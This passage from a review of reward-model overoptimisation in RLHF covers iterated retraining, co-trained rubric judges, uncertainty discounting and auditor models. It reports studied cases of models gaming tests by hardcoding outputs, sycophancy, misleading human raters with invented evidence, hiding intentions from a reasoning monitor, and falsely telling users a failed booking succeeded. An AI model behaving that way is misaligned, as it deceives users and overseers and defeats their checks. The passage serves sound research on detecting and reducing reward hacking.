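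The online feedback also did not penalize the policy for learning to copy whole sentences from the source. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96 percent of the Reddit posts and 84 percent of the news articles, and they liked the first three sentences of the source even better. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, but Ziegler and colleagues also suspected that some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy, when they were meant to judge quality more broadly. More labels of the same kind would have reinforced the copying.

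A coding mistake produced a much worse result by reversing the sign of the reward, so the policy trained to get the lowest score from the reward model. The reward included a penalty for moving away from natural language, so reversing the reward would normally have produced gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty itself, so the penalty still worked as intended, and the policy wrote fluent text that was as bad as possible by the labellers' standards. The instructions told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy soon wrote only that, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only when it had finished.

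Ziegler and colleagues say that an emergency cord, like the one workers can pull on a Toyota production line, would have let any labeller stop the run. This implies that people were seeing the texts while the training went wrong. Refitting the reward model to their low ratings could not fix the problem, because the code between the reward model and the policy reversed the sign of the reward. If a labeller's ratings led the reward model to score a text −3 instead of −1, the policy received 3 instead of 1 for writing it. A more accurate reward model would only have made the policy better at finding terrible text.

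Continuous feedback was also hard to run. A bug in any part stopped the whole system, and by the time the researchers identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers. Ziegler and colleagues recommended iterated RLHF instead, which freezes the reward model during each round of policy training and collects new comparisons only between rounds.

### Weekly rounds with human judges

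Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used this approach at Anthropic with models of up to 52 billion parameters. They first tested how a frozen reward model fails. They split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy on one of the two. Both models scored the policy's responses similarly at first, but after about 150,000 training samples the one used in training gave them higher scores, a sign that the policy was exploiting that model's particular errors.

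Bai and colleagues thought the reward models were unreliable at high scores because the data contained few very good answers. About once a week, they therefore had paid workers talk to the best policies and choose between pairs of replies. They added these choices to the earlier data, fitted new reward models, and trained new policies. RLHF tends to make a policy's answers less varied, so they used several versions of the policy at once to keep the comparisons diverse.

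The workers clearly preferred the resulting policies to those trained on the original data. The new policies also had about 20 percent more comparisons and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled test. They trained one policy on about 44,000 original comparisons and another on a mixture of about 15,000 comparisons each from the original data and two newer sets. One newer set came from policies trained in the online rounds, and in the other, an early reward model had chosen the best of several replies before the workers saw them. The amount of data and the settings were the same, but the workers preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so comparisons of better answers helped for reasons other than quantity.

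Bai and colleagues' instructions to workers caused another problem. To explore how their models could fail, they had workers try to provoke harmful replies and choose the more harmful of each pair. The data therefore showed many ways to be harmful but few good ways to handle a harmful request after the first exchange. Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any sensitive question, for instance recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Training on more requests for ordinary help partly fixed this. But more rounds with the same instructions would have given little evidence about what an excellent reply looks like, so Bai and colleagues planned to have workers choose the best reply instead.

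### Four rounds of retraining

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict how much retraining should help. They assumed that a and b stay the same in every round, and that each round moves the policy further in such a way that the distances add up. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the final gold reward is

d(a − b ln d + b ln k)

Retraining over k rounds therefore adds b d ln k to the gold reward. With made-up values of a = 1, b = 0.3 and d = 10, one round gives a gold reward of about 3.1, two give 5.2, three give 6.4 and four give 7.3, so each extra round adds less than the one before. In this formula, retraining leaves a unchanged, so it doesn't reduce the loss from random noise. Gao and colleagues left these assumptions for others to test.

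Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran such a test. Their policy was a language model with 410 million parameters, which they had already fine-tuned on example answers. The proxy reward models had 70 million parameters in the main tests and 160 million in others, and the gold model had 7 billion. Each round had five steps:

1. The latest policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
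2. The gold model picks the better answer in each pair.
3. A new proxy reward model trains on comparisons from one or more rounds, always starting from the same checkpoint.
4. The researchers choose a reward function based on the proxies trained so far.
5. A policy trains on this reward function for 6,000 steps of PPO.

Steps 3, 4 and 5 each involve a choice about how to use the earlier rounds:

| Choice | Options tested |
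|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train on | The latest round only, all rounds pooled, or an equal sample from each round that keeps the total constant |
| Which reward to optimise | The latest proxy, the average prediction of all proxies, the lowest prediction of any proxy, or a single proxy with averaged parameters |
| Where the policy starts | The original fine-tuned model, the previous round's final policy, or a blend of the previous round's starting and final policies |

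Wolf and colleagues ran each version for four rounds, with eight random seeds for every version except one, which had four. Every 300 steps, they compared proxy and gold scores on 2,000 instructions held out of training.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, versions that restarted from the original model kept the score positive even at high divergence, whichever comparisons they used. Pooling all the comparisons worked best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200, and this was already visible in the second round. Taking an equal sample from each round did slightly better than using only the latest round. Requiring the sample to include every instruction exactly once made little difference.

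Pooling has an advantage partly because it gives the reward model more data. By the fourth round, the pooled set had 4,000 comparisons, while the other versions still used 1,000. But those versions improved a lot after the first round too, which supports Bai and colleagues' finding that newer comparisons help even if the total stays the same. The first round may also be an easy baseline to beat, because 1,000 comparisons is below the minimum that Gao and colleagues' proxies needed, although Gao and colleagues used different models.

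With the smaller proxies, combining several reward models did no better than using the latest one. With the larger proxies, using the average or lowest of their predictions improved substantially and came close to pooling the data by the fourth round. Both methods have to run every earlier proxy during training, so they need more compute each round. Pooling the data makes each new reward model slower to train.

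Improvements became small after about three rounds, and no version eliminated overoptimisation. With pooled data and a fresh start each round, the average proxy and gold scores got closer. But errors among the highest-scoring answers may not show up in averages, so Wolf and colleagues also put both sets of scores on the same scale and compared their whole distributions. In every round, the mismatch grew again once the policy had moved far enough.

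Theory gives reason to doubt that more rounds of retraining would produce a stable reward model. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model stable if refitting it to the answers of the policy trained on it would leave it unchanged. A known theorem guarantees that repeated refitting reaches a stable model, but only if a small change in the reward model causes a small change in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning doesn't generally satisfy this condition, since a slightly higher score for one kind of answer can make the policy switch to it completely. Repeated refitting may still reach a stable model, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

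### Correcting the reward and correcting the policy

Whether training recovered from a bad round depended most on the starting policy. Wolf and colleagues compared two versions that both sampled equally from each round's comparisons. One restarted from the original fine-tuned model each round and improved every time. The other continued from its previous policy and overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth.

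Blending the starting and final policies gave results between these two. The blended version improved steadily on average, and improved more with the larger reward model, but seeds that had badly overoptimised didn't recover.

Correcting the reward may not fix a policy, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the policy still produces. Suppose the original model gives a plain, accurate answer one time in ten, and an overoptimised policy gives one only once in a million. In 1,000 attempts, the original model produces about 100 such answers for the new reward model to score highly. The overoptimised policy will almost certainly produce none, so training cannot reinforce them. Wolf and colleagues report that the continuing policy's answers had become much less varied. Even with a corrected score, the CoastRunners boat would never receive the reward for finishing the race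 if it never left the lagoon.

This suggests that new comparisons can correct how the reward ranks answers without getting the policy to produce the answers that the reward now ranks highest. Designers who intend to retrain should therefore keep a copy of the policy from before it overoptimised.

This experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of the policy and the reward model, because the policy also wrote the answers for the next set of comparisons. If a policy gives nearly the same bad answer twice, the gold model's choice between them gives the reward model little to learn from. The continuing version may therefore have had a worse reward model as well as a worse policy. A cleaner test would train the failed policy with the reward model from the successful version.

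Gao and colleagues' prediction assumed that distances add up from round to round, which fits a policy that continues training from the previous round. In Wolf and colleagues' test, this approach failed, but restarting the policy at a distance of zero each round succeeded. Restarting discards what the policy learned in earlier rounds, and Wolf and colleagues note that this limits how far the policy can improve.

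Restarting the policy also requires a reward model that can train it from the beginning. In McKinney and colleagues' robot tests, jointly learned rewards often couldn't do this. Pooling comparisons across rounds may help because the first round covers answers like those a restarted policy gives at first, and later rounds cover the answers it gives after training.

The main limits of this evidence are the size of the models and the simulated judge. A policy with 410 million parameters is tiny by current standards, and a larger one might recover more easily or find subtler errors to exploit. The same gold model both labelled the comparisons and graded the results. If it had given copied sentences higher scores, as Ziegler and colleagues' labellers preferred them, retraining would have moved the policy towards copying and the gold score would have risen. Bai and colleagues used much larger models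 and human judges, but trained new policies every round and didn't test whether an overoptimised one could recover.

People are also slower and more expensive than a gold model. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, calls iterated RLHF effective but costly and time-consuming.

### Larger judges and more comparisons

Designers could avoid retraining the reward model if one large set of comparisons worked as well as several smaller rounds. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studied how much a frozen reward model improves with more data. The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons, all between answers from one fixed policy.

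Their theory treats the reward of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. If p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and K is the limit on KL divergence, then the average gain over the starting policy is at most

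σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

If p is 1 percent and M is 100,000, the logarithm is about 7.6, so the gain can't exceed 3.9 standard deviations, however far the policy moves. Ten times as many comparisons would raise this limit only to about 4.5. Aouad and colleagues conclude that designers should increase K roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller K would miss possible gains, and a larger one would risk overoptimisation.

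In the experiments, the best gold reward that each proxy reached grew about as slowly as the theory predicts. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 80.3 percent for √M. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0 percent, so the two logarithmic formulas fit almost equally well. The advantage of √(ln M) was clearer for the larger proxies. Under either formula, each further gain requires multiplying the amount of data.

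This suggests that collecting all the comparisons at the start is inefficient, but it doesn't show how much retraining would save. Aouad and colleagues assume that researchers choose which answers to compare without knowing anything about their rewards, and they leave adaptive collection to future work. Because rewards in their model are independent, finding one good answer also doesn't help researchers find another. Iterated RLHF relies on earlier answers helping to find better ones, since a policy trained on one set of comparisons writes better answers for the next.

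### Discounting uncertain rewards

Another approach trains the policy to avoid answers whose scores are uncertain. The lowest-prediction rule that Wolf and colleagues tested is a simple version. Suppose three reward models score one answer 9, 2 and 1, and another answer 3, 3 and 3. The first answer has the higher average (4 to 3), but the second has the higher minimum (3 to 1). A policy trained on the minimum learns to produce the second answer, and the score of 9, which may be a mistake, doesn't affect the result.

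Aouad and colleagues cite a theoretical result that supports such caution. A policy trained on the best-fitting reward model can fail when a policy trained on a deliberately pessimistic reward estimate succeeds, provided the comparisons cover the relevant answers well enough.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) gives a reward less weight when several networks disagree strongly about an action's future reward, or when human raters disagree strongly about the reward. Singha reports up to 93.6 percent fewer incidents of reward hacking, and almost no safety violations even with 30 percent noise in the ratings. The tests used grid worlds and simulated robots with artificial raters, so they provide only indirect evidence about language models.

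The method assumes that rewards are more likely to be wrong where the networks or raters disagree. This assumption often fails when they share the same mistake. If most labellers prefer copied sentences, they and the reward models trained on their choices will agree, so the method would leave the faulty reward at nearly full weight. It can also discourage a new kind of answer that is better, because reward models disagree about good and bad unfamiliar answers alike.

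Discounting also doesn't correct the reward model. It makes the policy avoid uncertain answers, so people may never see and judge them. Ziegler and colleagues suggested using uncertainty to choose which answers people compare in the next batch, so that each round collects the evidence that would most improve the reward model.

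## Experiments on training the judge together with the language model

Some developers avoid learned rewards where they can, partly because the reward model would need repeated retraining. In *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek said it did not train its reasoning model R1-Zero on a neural reward model because large-scale reinforcement learning might lead to reward hacking, and because retraining the reward model would take extra computing power and complicate the process. DeepSeek used fixed rules instead. For a maths problem, a program compared the final answer with the known one, and for a programming problem, it ran the code on test cases.

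A fixed checker is enough if the designers want only a correct result, the checker can recognise one reliably, and the policy can't interfere with the check. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns that these conditions often fail. A checker that looks only at the final answer rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound argument, so a model may learn to guess and then invent the reasoning. A coding agent may also be able to rewrite the tests that check its code.

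Many requests have no single correct answer that a program can check replies against. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a distressed user who first needs reassurance, then understanding, and later advice. DeepSeek itself turned to reward models for general requests when it trained the full R1 model. Researchers have also tried to train the judge alongside the policy for such requests.

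### Scoring answers against a rubric

Most of these systems use a rubric, a list of written criteria that are each worth a number of points. A language model judge decides which criteria an answer meets. The score is the total points for those criteria divided by the highest total possible. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and −4 for recommending a wrong dose. An answer that advises emergency care but gets the dose wrong scores (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125.

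Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, generates several answers to each prompt and scores them. It subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces the answer. Scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.5 give advantages of about 0.58 for the first three answers and −1.73 for the last. If all four answers score 1, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

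A fixed rubric therefore becomes less useful as the policy improves, because in more and more groups every answer meets all the criteria and the rubric can't distinguish between them. The policy may also learn to meet the criteria superficially, so that the rubric gives high scores to answers that don't deserve them. These problems need different solutions because either can occur without the other.

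In 2025, researchers tried several ways of updating the judge. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, used an outside language model to compare the current policy's answers with those of a reference policy and turn the differences into new criteria. Shao, Asai and colleagues, in *DR Tulu*, trained a research agent on rubrics that changed with the agent's latest reports. In both systems the criteria change but the model that applies them stays fixed, and the reward reflects what the designers want mainly through that model's judgement.

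In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues trained the reward model alongside the policy on maths problems with known answers, where a rule can identify correct solutions with high precision. Their system pairs correct solutions with incorrect ones and keeps training the reward model on these pairs, so the verified answers tie it to the intended reward.

### Training a rubric writer at every step

Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, trained a policy and a rubric generator together. Both use the same base model, with a separate small set of added weights for each role. Each training step has four parts:

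1. The policy writes several answers to a question, and the generator writes several rubrics for it.
2. A much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judges every answer against every rubric.
3. Each answer earns its average score across the rubrics, and each rubric earns a reward of its own.
4. GRPO updates the policy and then the generator.

The reward for a rubric gives equal weight to four measures:

- how widely the answers' scores vary under the rubric
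- how much its criteria differ from one another in meaning
- how closely it resembles a rubric written beforehand for the same question
- how much the policy's answers improve, according to the prewritten rubric, when the policy revises them to fit the new one

The prewritten rubrics tie the generator to the intended reward. Without them, it could do well on the first measure by using an irrelevant criterion. For example, a rubric that required only an even number of words would split the answers roughly in half, which gives the largest possible variation.

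Ding and colleagues trained on 4,000 questions from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics. They tested the policies on 1,000 harder HealthBench questions and on three other benchmarks: RaR-Medicine, which is also medical; MT-Bench, which covers general conversation; and FollowBench, which measures how often a model follows every part of an instruction. The results below are for a model with 4 billion parameters.

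| Training | HealthBench, % of points | RaR-Medicine, % of points | MT-Bench, first turn, out of 10 | FollowBench, % fully followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 56.0 | 7.82 | 47.8 |
| Imitation of a stronger model, where all the methods below start | 23.8 | 45.7 | 7.50 | 38.8 |
| Fixed prewritten rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 6.04 | 32.5 |
| Online rubric elicitation | 8.0 | 38.7 | 6.40 | 23.7 |
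| EvoRubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 7.74 | 53.9 |
| EvoRubrics without prewritten rubrics | 34.0 | 41.7 | 6.55 | 34.5 |

Fixed rubrics improved results on HealthBench but worsened them on the other three benchmarks, so the policy had probably learned behaviors that helped only with those rubrics. EvoRubrics did better than fixed rubrics on all four benchmarks. With an 8-billion-parameter model, its lead over fixed rubrics on HealthBench was smaller (42.3 percent to 38.3 percent). Online elicitation scored 37.7 percent on HealthBench with this larger model, so its collapse with the smaller model may not be typical.

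Some of the improvement doesn't come from training the generator, since a generator frozen at its starting point also produced a better policy than the prewritten rubrics did, though not as good as the full system's. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once. They also used the same DeepSeek model as the judge in training and evaluation, so the policy may have learned what that model tends to rate highly.

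### Step scores that must add up to the outcome

When a task has a checkable answer, the answer can help train the judge. In *ARCO*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer questions that require several searches, such as the founding year of the university where Sergei Tokarev taught. The agent gets an outcome of 1 if its final answer exactly matches the known one and 0 otherwise. An agent that correctly guesses 1755 gets the same outcome as one that finds the university and looks up the date.

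ARCO therefore adds a rubric model that assesses every step. For each search or final answer, it writes three criteria, scores the action on each from −1 to 1, and averages the scores. While the agent trains, the rubric model also trains to reduce

(sum of the step scores − outcome)²

Suppose the rubric model overrates repeated searches. It gives two of them 0.4 each and the final answer 0.2, but the answer is wrong. The step scores add up to 1 when they should add up to 0, so the penalty is 1 and training lowers the scores. A wrong judgement can thus lead to evidence that it is wrong, much as a false prediction does in JIRP.

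The sum doesn't determine how to divide the credit among the steps. In a successful episode of three steps, scores of 1, 0 and 0 and scores of 0, 0 and 1 both satisfy the constraint. Other episodes help narrow down the division only if they combine the same kinds of steps with different outcomes. The constraint also can't fully solve the problem of lucky guesses, because the step scores in an episode that succeeds by a lucky guess must still add up to 1.

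Another penalty, based on KL divergence, keeps the wording of the rubrics close to that of the initial rubric model. Tian and colleagues added it because the rubric model could otherwise learn to write meaningless text that happened to produce convenient scores. They had trained the initial model on criteria and scores that GPT-5.4 wrote for episodes produced by GPT-4o-mini. They chose this weaker model because a nearly perfect agent would have given the rubric model few mistakes to learn from. For the first few passes through the data, they trained the agent only on outcomes so that the rubric model could catch up with the agent's behaviour.

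They compared methods on three sets of questions with two small language models. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers:

| Questions and model | Best result from outcomes alone | Fixed rubric for each question | ARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 41.0 | 38.0 | 42.8 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 35.0 | 29.6 | 36.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, Qwen3-4B | 63.4 | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 58.2 | 53.8 | 59.6 |
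| MuSiQue, Qwen3-4B | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| MuSiQue, Llama-3.2-3B | 18.8 | 16.0 | 21.6 |

ARCO came first in all six cases, but its lead over the best alternative was only 4 to 14 questions in test sets of 500. The fixed rubrics did worse than outcomes alone in five of the six cases, and the evolving rubrics from *DR Tulu*, which Tian and colleagues also tested, did worse in all six. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B scored 32.2 percent after training with the evolving rubrics, compared with 34.4 percent without any training. This supports DeepSeek's choice for tasks with known answers, where adding a judge can easily make the reward worse.

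In ARCO's tests on HotpotQA with Qwen3-4B, replacing the criteria for each step with three fixed ones reduced accuracy from 42.8 to 38.0 percent, and removing the written criteria reduced it to 39.8 percent. These tests didn't include a version that froze the rubric model while the agent trained, so they don't show how much of the gain came from training the two together. A rubric model with 0.6 billion parameters did as well as one with 4 billion.

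### Deciding when to update the rubrics

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, argue that updating a judge on a fixed schedule is wasteful. They first trained one model as both policy and rubric generator, using the fixed schedule of an earlier system called EvoLM. At checkpoints up to step 800, all the answers in a group had the same score in 27 to 32 percent of groups. By step 1,000 this had risen to 44 percent, and benchmark results had hardly changed since step 500.

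Their own system, RACE, uses the same model in both roles, with a smaller frozen model as the judge. It sorts each group of eight answers before deciding what to do with it:

| Scores | Answers | What RACE does |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly different | Any | Trains the policy on them |
| Nearly tied | Nearly the same | Skips them |
| Nearly tied | Varied | Skips them, but stores the best- and worst-scoring answers for training the rubric generator |

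RACE switches to training the generator when too many groups have scores that are all high and nearly equal. It switches back when the generator's reward stops improving. To calculate that reward, RACE scores a stored pair of answers with a new rubric, then takes the score of the answer the old rubric preferred and subtracts the score of the other. It divides this difference by the difference under the old rubric, or by 0.05 if the old difference was smaller than that, and limits the result to between −1 and 1. If the old rubric gave the answers 0.82 and 0.80, a new rubric that gives them 0.9 and 0.7 earns 1, while one that gives them 0.7 and 0.9 earns −1.

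If the old rubric ranked a pair of answers wrongly, RACE penalises any new rubric that corrects the ranking. The old ranking can also be arbitrary, because RACE chooses the two answers by a fixed rule when their scores are tied. About 5 percent of the stored pairs had score differences below 0.025. If all eight answers to a maths problem are correct and clear, a good rubric should score them alike, and training the generator to separate them may make it reward irrelevant differences.

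Chen and colleagues tested the policies on eight benchmarks in subjects such as maths, programming and general knowledge. RACE averaged 73.0, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM and 71.0 for fixed rubrics written by GPT-4.1. It beat EvoLM on every benchmark, with the same number of policy updates and fewer than half as many rubric updates. Most of the benchmarks have known answers, so the improvement can't simply reflect the preferences of the judge used in training. But RACE's average fell to 71.4, about the same as EvoLM's, when they set shorter targets for the two phases or a lower target for the share of groups to skip.

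The rubrics also became more specific. For a prompt about the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48, EvoLM's rubric required the correct maximum, while RACE's gave it as 144 square units. A weak judge can check a number more easily than it can solve the problem. But the same model writes both the rubric and the answers. If it wrongly calculated the maximum as 140, it could write 140 into the rubric and then earn reward for answering 140, and nothing in the training would reveal the mistake.

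### Judges trained without outside evidence

Wang and colleagues warn that a judge and a policy that adapt to each other without outside evidence can settle on the same error. They cite URPO, a system that trains one model as both policy and judge, as evidence that purely self-generated rewards often fail to produce a reliable judge. They take this to mean that human preference data are still necessary.

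This could happen in the version of EvoRubrics without prewritten rubrics. Its generator earns reward for varied scores, varied criteria, and answers that improve under its own rubric after the policy revises them. Suppose two of four answers recommend antibiotics for a cold. A criterion that requires antibiotics gives the answers scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and one that forbids them gives 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the scores vary equally. If the policy can revise every answer to meet either criterion, the average score rises by 0.5 in both cases. The generator therefore can't learn from these rewards whether to require antibiotics or forbid them, just as we can't infer from the tea drinker's behaviour whether she likes tea.

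The generator's initial knowledge has to steer training in the right direction, and a well-trained language model will usually have learned that antibiotics don't cure colds. This may explain why the version without prewritten rubrics still did well on HealthBench, although it also got some outside information from its judge, DeepSeek-V3.2. On the other three benchmarks, it did worse than before the joint training. In a separate test of how well its rubrics pick the better of two answers, accuracy rose from 29 to 54 percent on safety questions but fell from 54 to 45 percent on following instructions. Ding and colleagues suggest that the criteria had drifted towards the safety concerns common in medical data.

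RACE uses no human labels or verified answers in training, yet it improved on most benchmarks, so Wang and colleagues' conclusion looks too strong as a general rule. However, RACE has a separate frozen judge. Its benchmarks also mostly cover areas where the starting model already knew a lot, so they don't show whether the method would work if the model began with a mistaken idea of what people want.

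Human comparisons can tie a rubric generator to the intended reward even if the generator isn't updated while the policy trains. Huang and colleagues collected 2,800 pairs of replies from emotional-support conversations, with three people judging each pair. They rewarded the generator for writing rubrics that scored the preferred reply higher, then froze it and trained a policy on its rubrics. The frozen generator still writes new criteria for every turn of a conversation. On one empathy benchmark with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the score rose from 28.1 for the best earlier method to 83.5. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, it rose only from 25.4 to 38.4, so the size of the gain depends heavily on the judge. Some of the benefit attributed to co-training may come from fitting the criteria to the situation, which a frozen generator can also do.

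### Measuring exploitation directly

Higher benchmark scores show that a policy has improved, but not that co-training corrected a fault in its reward. The main experiments with EvoRubrics, ARCO and RACE didn't introduce a known fault into the judge and check whether training removed it. A simple test would start with a rubric that wrongly rewards long answers, then measure whether later rubrics still do.

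Chen and colleagues also compared RACE with a conventional reward model, and the results show why indirect evidence is hard to interpret. On RewardBench2, which tests whether a judge can recognise the better answer, the reward model scored 86.4 and RACE's rubrics 49.2. Yet the policy trained with the reward model had the lowest average on the eight benchmarks, at 63.5. That policy may have exploited errors that RewardBench2 doesn't cover, but Chen and colleagues didn't measure exploitation, and the reward may have been unsuitable in some other way.

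*Cooper* provides more direct evidence, because checking solutions against known answers can show when the reward model approves wrong solutions. It reports that updating the reward model reduced reward hacking, and that average accuracy rose by 0.54 percentage points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) freeze the reward model and train a second model, the Auditor, to detect when a policy is exploiting it. First, a policy called the Hacker learns to get high rewards while avoiding detection. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations and learns to distinguish the Hacker's exploits from answers that people preferred. The researchers then freeze the Auditor and train a new policy, multiplying each reward by a factor that depends on the Auditor's estimate that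 the answer is genuine. In the simplest version, this factor is the estimate itself, so an exploit with a reward of 8 and an estimate of 0.1 receives 0.8, while a genuine answer with a reward of 5 and an estimate of 0.9 receives 4.5.

They tested three kinds of exploitation. A sycophantic model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. A coding model can game visible tests, for instance by writing the expected outputs into its program. A model can also write needlessly long answers. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

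| Training | Sycophancy | Gaming of tests | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% | 142 |
| Frozen reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% | 341 |
| Frozen reward model with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 43.7% | 261 |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 32.3% | 184 |
| Frozen reward model with the Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% | 157 |

Retraining the reward model on discovered exploits fixed part of the problem, but discounting suspicious rewards worked better. In the sycophancy test, the Auditor also kept nearly all the gain in helpfulness, scoring 78.6, compared with 79.2 for ordinary training and 70.4 for the retrained reward model. Still, nearly a fifth of the programs gamed the tests, about five times the rate before reinforcement learning.

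A policy that trains against an auditor could learn to avoid detection instead of behaving better. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained against a monitor of its written reasoning learned to hide its intentions and kept exploiting the task. Beigi and colleagues argue that their Auditor can resist this because it has already trained against a Hacker that tried to evade it. A stronger policy might still find exploits that the Hacker never used.

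The Auditor also learns what a genuine answer looks like from the comparisons used to train the reward model, so it can inherit the labellers' mistakes, such as a preference for copied sentences. Beigi and colleagues reduced this risk by checking the preferred answers against a separate measure for each task, but that measure has to be more reliable than the labellers.

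## Evidence from human raters and deployed models

Unlike a simulated rater, which is given the true score, a person has to work out whether an answer is right, often in a few minutes, and may like it for reasons unrelated to its quality. If a policy learns to get high ratings without giving better answers, further ratings can reinforce the mistake they were supposed to correct.

### Approval of wrong answers

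Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained 7-billion-parameter language models, which are small and old by today's standards, on two tasks with known answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem.

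For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. They had too few human ratings of programs to fit a reward model, so they based the reward on how people checked programs. Raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, and the reward was given for passing the two simplest tests for the problem. This reward agreed with a rater's judgement nearly as well as a second rater did.

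The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers to judge the answers and 10 students who knew Python to judge the programs. Raters had 3 minutes for an answer and 10 minutes for a program, and they didn't know whether the model had been trained with RLHF. Readers earned $3 for judging an answer correctly and $1.50 for judging it incorrectly.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
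|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right. The last column covers only problems that a model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows that the wrong outputs themselves became more convincing. Depending on the setup, 71 to 90 percent of raters made more mistakes after the models were trained, so a few gullible raters can't explain the result. Raters also spent about as much time judging the outputs as before.

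In the first row, raters were wrong more than half the time. If half the answers are correct, this means they approved wrong answers more often than right ones. A reward model refitted to their judgements would then learn to score wrong answers higher, and collecting more judgements would only make it more confident in that ranking.

The trained models invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs also became harder to read. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test that a rater wrote, but after training they could pass all three to five. The reward was at fault, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

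### What the reward model could not see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found a simpler explanation for much of the result. The stories average about 5,000 tokens, or word pieces, but the policy saw only about the first 482. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88 percent of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. A policy that answered the other 13 percent or so correctly and guessed the rest would be right about 57 percent of the time, so the policy had little room to improve on its initial accuracy of about 52 percent.

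Because the reward model didn't receive the story, it could score an argument on how convincing it sounded but not on whether it was true, and no number of extra comparisons would have changed that.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, this time giving both the policy and the reward model the full story. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent as the reward rose. When they removed the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

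Chandna and colleagues report Wen's reply that the human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either. They respond that those judges had other sources of information. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with human raters or retrain the models that used the other two rewards. In the programming task, the setup cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense, hard-to-read code.

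The critique doesn't contradict the finding that people approved more wrong answers after training, but it suggests that the policy learned to persuade because it had little chance of learning to be right. Wen and colleagues' figures are therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, but better evidence of what can happen when neither the reward model nor a hurried rater can check an answer.

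### Feedback from users

Paid raters are expensive, while chatbot users give free feedback by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. This feedback also arrives continuously and concerns the current policy, which earlier experiments suggested should help. But the policy can influence the users who give the feedback.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using another language model to play the users and rate the replies. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest policy and trained it to produce more of what the simulated users had rated highly and less of what they had rated poorly. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

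The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already had safety training and behaved well almost everywhere. Within a few rounds, it learned to support harmful plans when users wanted support and to agree with users' political views, however extreme. In another test, a booking tool failed, but the user didn't see the error. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

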